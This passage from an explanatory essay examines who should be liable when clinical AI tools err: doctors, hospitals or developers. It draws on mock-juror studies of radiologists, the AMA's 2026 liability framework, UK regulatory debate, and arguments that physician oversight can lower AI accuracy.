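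Most of these duties do not apply yet. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for emergency triage systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but they mainly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, large-scale risks. A hospital doctor in the EU who asks a general chatbot for a dose may be using a tool that is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system. If the dose is wrong, the patient's most straightforward claim is still against the doctor or the hospital.

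## How jurors assign blame and how responsibility might be shared

In experiments, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a finding if an AI had flagged it than if no AI was used. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to go along with software even when they think it is wrong. Doctors' organisations want developers and hospitals to carry more of the liability. Their argument is strongest when a hospital requires a tool whose output nobody has time to check.

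### Experiments with mock jurors

In US malpractice trials, a lay jury usually decides whether the doctor was careless. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. In one hypothetical case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI. The table gives the main results for the brain bleed.

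| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung case, 78.7% sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When an AI also missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient was about six points lower than with no AI, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of this size. When the AI found the bleed, the share was about 17 points higher than with no AI.

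Bernstein thinks the error rates helped radiologists because people otherwise assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". The rates may also have helped because, if an AI's all-clear results are rarely wrong, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see, and jurors may forgive a radiologist for missing it too. Either way, a defence lawyer would want to know the tool's error rate, and a hospital that doesn't monitor its tools can't supply one.

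The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding much worse, and suffered permanent brain damage.

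Among participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% among those who read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. The true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

The patient's injury was identical, and both radiologists had rejected a correct warning. Participants apparently gave credit for the extra care, as they should under negligence law. The experiment can't show whether they valued the second look or the opinion the radiologist formed before seeing the AI's. Forming an opinion first has had mixed effects on accuracy, so a hospital could adopt the routine for legal protection without catching more errors. Reading scans twice also takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026).

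In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. An AI recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the physician's decision harmed the patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce how harshly participants judged the physician.

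That second result is hard to reconcile with the usual legal analysis, in which a doctor who gives standard care is fairly safe from liability whatever the software recommends. It also may not hold outside the United States, because in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability instead of lay jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) extended the research to such legal systems with a randomised trial.

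### The pressure to defer

A radiologist who believes an AI's warning is a false alarm has a legal incentive to follow it anyway. Correctly overruling the warning goes unnoticed, but if the radiologist is wrong, a jury may well be harsher than if the hospital had never bought the AI. Following a false alarm usually leads only to another scan. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird also pointed out that the needless tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everyone pays for them.

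Deferring to an AI sometimes does worse damage. If an AI wrongly reports a brain bleed in a patient whose stroke was caused by a clot, a radiologist who defers to it may deprive the patient of t-PA, which has to be given within hours. The patient may be left disabled, but is less likely to sue than one who bled after receiving t-PA, because the harm came from a missed treatment.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 32.3% were concerned about their legal position when they overruled the AI, and 30.8% agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. The survey doesn't show whether the legal worry changed what they reported. A doctor who always defers to the AI can still be liable for following wrong advice.

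None of these experiments involved a language model. An imaging AI gives a yes or no about one scan, whereas a chatbot may list ten possible diagnoses. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about a patient's breathlessness and dismisses the seventh of its ten suggestions, a clot in the lung, and the patient then dies of a clot. The family's lawyer could show the jury the chat log, which includes the correct diagnosis. The defence could reply that the other nine suggestions were wrong and that no doctor could have investigated all ten. No published study has tested how jurors would respond to these arguments.

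The participants read short written cases and answered individually. A real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates, which might weaken or strengthen the effect. Expectations about juries also affect cases that never reach trial, because lawyers settle according to what they think a jury would do.

### The American Medical Association's position

In late October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, published a framework that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. Under the framework, responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to know about a risk and prevent it. Physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health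 systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also criticises the indemnity terms that let vendors pass their losses to hospitals.

In November the AMA went further and asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

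The best argument for placing responsibility on whoever can most easily prevent an error is the time it saves. Suppose doctors ask a chatbot a million questions a year about doses, and it often ignores kidney function. Spending three minutes checking each answer would take doctors 50,000 hours a year. The developer might find and fix the fault in a few hundred hours, and is more likely to do so if it has to pay for the injuries. But only the doctor knows when a patient's kidneys have got worse overnight, so the same principle puts that risk on the doctor.

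Developers also know things that doctors can't find out for themselves. In an interview with TechNation, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA listed what physicians say they need to know about an AI tool, including its clinical effectiveness, its limitations and how its developers handled bias. Ehrenfeld said developers have to disclose very little of this for tools that the FDA doesn't regulate.

The words "as intended" weaken the AMA's proposal because the developer decides what the intended use is. If a chatbot's terms require doctors to verify every answer, a doctor who doesn't verify a dose hasn't used it as intended and would get no protection. A developer could write terms so demanding that hardly any doctor would qualify. A law would need to define reasonable use independently of the developer's terms.

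Protecting doctors from liability could also give them less reason to check a model's statements. Their conscience and the risk of losing their licence would still be reasons to check, but malpractice law exists partly because those aren't always enough. Unless the developer is liable and insured, this protection would also leave an injured patient with nobody to claim compensation from. The AMA's demand for compulsory insurance answers part of this objection.

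The AMA's position on liability is also in some tension with its other policies. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it thinks AI should assist physicians, not replace their judgement. An AMA policy reported in June 2026 calls for tools that give physicians information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust". Critics can fairly ask why physicians should keep the final say but not the liability that goes with it. Medical Economics reported that a speaker at a 2025 AMA panel told physicians they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The two positions are compatible if physicians answer for their own judgement and developers answer for faults that physicians couldn't have seen.

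### Replies from developers, device makers and hospitals

Developers have mostly stated their position in their terms of use, which leave care decisions to the clinician. The case for this is that a developer sees only what the doctor types, and can't examine the patient, know whether the doctor has left something out, or stop the doctor from acting on an answer. A general chatbot also has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all. If its developer had to pay for every injury that followed a wrong answer, the developer might make it refuse medical questions altogether, and patients would lose its good advice.

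Developers don't examine patients, so they can reasonably object to paying for all the harm, but this is a weak objection to paying for faults they knew about or could have found by testing. Drug companies don't examine patients either, and they are still liable for defective drugs. The objection is also weaker when a company advertises its product to doctors as a clinical tool.

AdvaMed, the trade group for US device makers, has focused on regulation. Bettelheim reports that the group wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That may be sensible for a low-risk product, but a developer that doesn't monitor its product is less likely to learn of a fault, and the AMA's principle depends on somebody knowing about the fault.

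Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI performs, because the systems are opaque and their flaws are hard to identify. Hospitals can't inspect a model's inner workings, but they can compare its output with their own patients' records, which the developer may never see. A hospital is probably also the only party that knows how much time its doctors have to check the output.

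### The debate in the UK

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations in September 2026. It warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame when AI goes wrong, and said they shouldn't be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage.

Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims and complaints, welcomed this. Its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, said responsibility should sit with those best able to control or mitigate the risks, which is close to the AMA's principle. But she was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. She thought clearer rules would protect doctors from blame for software errors and push developers towards safer designs. Medical Protection has an interest here, since it helps pay for doctors'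 defence.

The disagreement matters because excusing a doctor doesn't by itself give the patient a claim against anyone else. If a court accepts that the doctor couldn't have caught an error, and product liability law doesn't clearly cover the software, the patient may get nothing. In the NHS, hospitals usually pay negligence damages for the doctors they employ, so the problem is partly about who gets blamed. The General Medical Council can still investigate the doctor.

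*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council has also received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI.

### Whether a human check makes the clinician responsible

The usual argument for holding clinicians liable is that they checked the output or should have. It is persuasive when checking would have been easy, as with the blood thinner dose.

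The argument that doctors are the final safeguard is much less persuasive when checking is impractical, because it blames them for errors they have no means to prevent. At one minute a page, checking a summary against a 500-page record would take more than eight hours, and doctors need the summary because they don't have that time. The AMA gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may have no way to verify what information it used. An AI that sorts patients by urgency can also misjudge a patient's condition before any doctor knows the patient is there.

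A doctor who chooses a tool they can't check takes a risk with the patient's safety and could reasonably be held responsible for that choice. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a doctor who had no choice about using the tool. This distinction is one response to the objection that excusing doctors who couldn't check a tool's output would let them sign anything they were too busy to read.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors challenge the human check more radically in a *JAMA* essay of August 2026. They argue that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their evidence, which includes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. In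 these experiments, people who were better than the AI improved with its help, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let $e$ be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the checker corrects, and $s$ the share of right answers that the checker replaces with wrong ones. Checking improves accuracy only if

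$$e \times c > (1-e) \times s$$

Suppose a doctor corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the doctor corrects 100 and spoils 40. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the doctor corrects 25 and spoils about 48.

The CORA study had a result of this kind, since the dermatology physicians would have scored higher by always accepting CORA's answer.

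Emanuel and colleagues also expect physicians to get worse at checking, because people who rely on AI lose practice. Medical Economics notes that researchers have already documented this among doctors who use AI during colonoscopies.

There are several good objections. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) points out that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and a real patient may give a model incomplete or confusing information. Some comparisons were also unfair to the physicians. In one, Microsoft's system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI. Emanuel and colleagues dismiss it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but newer models have also overtaken those in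 their own evidence. Two of these four writers have commercial interests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

An error count also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. A doctor who makes 48 minor recommendations worse but stops one fatal overdose may have done more good than harm. The argument also applies only to tasks that AI reliably does better than doctors. Emanuel and colleagues themselves exempt radiology, the specialty used in most of the mock-jury research.

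If intervention by doctors makes care worse on even a few tasks, making them liable for every model error they fail to catch would encourage them to intervene on those tasks too. Removing the doctor from those tasks would avoid this problem, but current liability rules assume that a human supervises the model. Without a doctor, the company or hospital that ran the model would have to answer for its errors.

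### A tool the doctor chose and a tool the hospital required

Two invented cases show where the positions differ. The first is the blood thinner case from the opening section, in which the doctor chose to use the chatbot and didn't check the dose. In the second, a hospital requires its doctors to use software that summarises patients' records, and gives them ten minutes for each admission. One patient's record is 500 pages long, and the summary leaves out a serious stomach bleed from six years earlier. The doctor prescribes a blood thinner at the correct dose, and the patient bleeds again.

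| Position | Chatbot the doctor chose | Summary tool the hospital required |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician answers for the final decision | Doctor | Doctor |
| Whoever could best know and prevent the risk answers (AMA framework, Medical Protection) | Mainly the doctor; also the developer if it knew of the fault | Hospital and developer |
| The law protects doctors who use a tool as intended (AMA policy) | Doctor, if intended use includes checking doses | Hospital, because it required the tool; possibly the developer |
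| Vendors are responsible for monitoring performance (hospitals) | Developer, if monitoring would have revealed the fault | Developer |
| Humans stop checking where AI is better (Emanuel and colleagues) | No change without proof that the chatbot is better at dosing | If the tool is proven better, whoever runs it |

The last row is an inference, since the essay is about accuracy and doesn't settle who should pay.

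Under most of the positions, the doctor is at least partly responsible in the first case. The doctor picked the tool, knew the fact that mattered and could have found the right dose in three minutes. In the second case, blaming the doctor would do little to prevent the next injury, because the next doctor will also have only ten minutes. The hospital could allow more time, test the tool on old records or stop requiring it, and the developer could reduce the omissions. The doctor should still be held responsible for missing anything easy to discover, such as a bleed the patient mentioned at admission.

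*Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents favoured sharing responsibility between the radiologist and the manufacturer, while another 41% expected the radiologist to bear it. Sharing can be hard on patients if they have to work out which company caused which part of the injury. A simpler arrangement would let the patient claim the full amount from the hospital, which would then recover the developer's share. Indemnity terms could prevent the hospital from recovering that share, which is a good reason for the AMA to oppose them.

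The line between choosing a tool and having to use it isn't always clear. At Penda Health in Kenya, clinicians were free to ignore AI Consult's warnings, but managers ranked them partly on how often their visits ended with a red light. A law that made organisations liable only for tools they formally require would not cover that kind of pressure.
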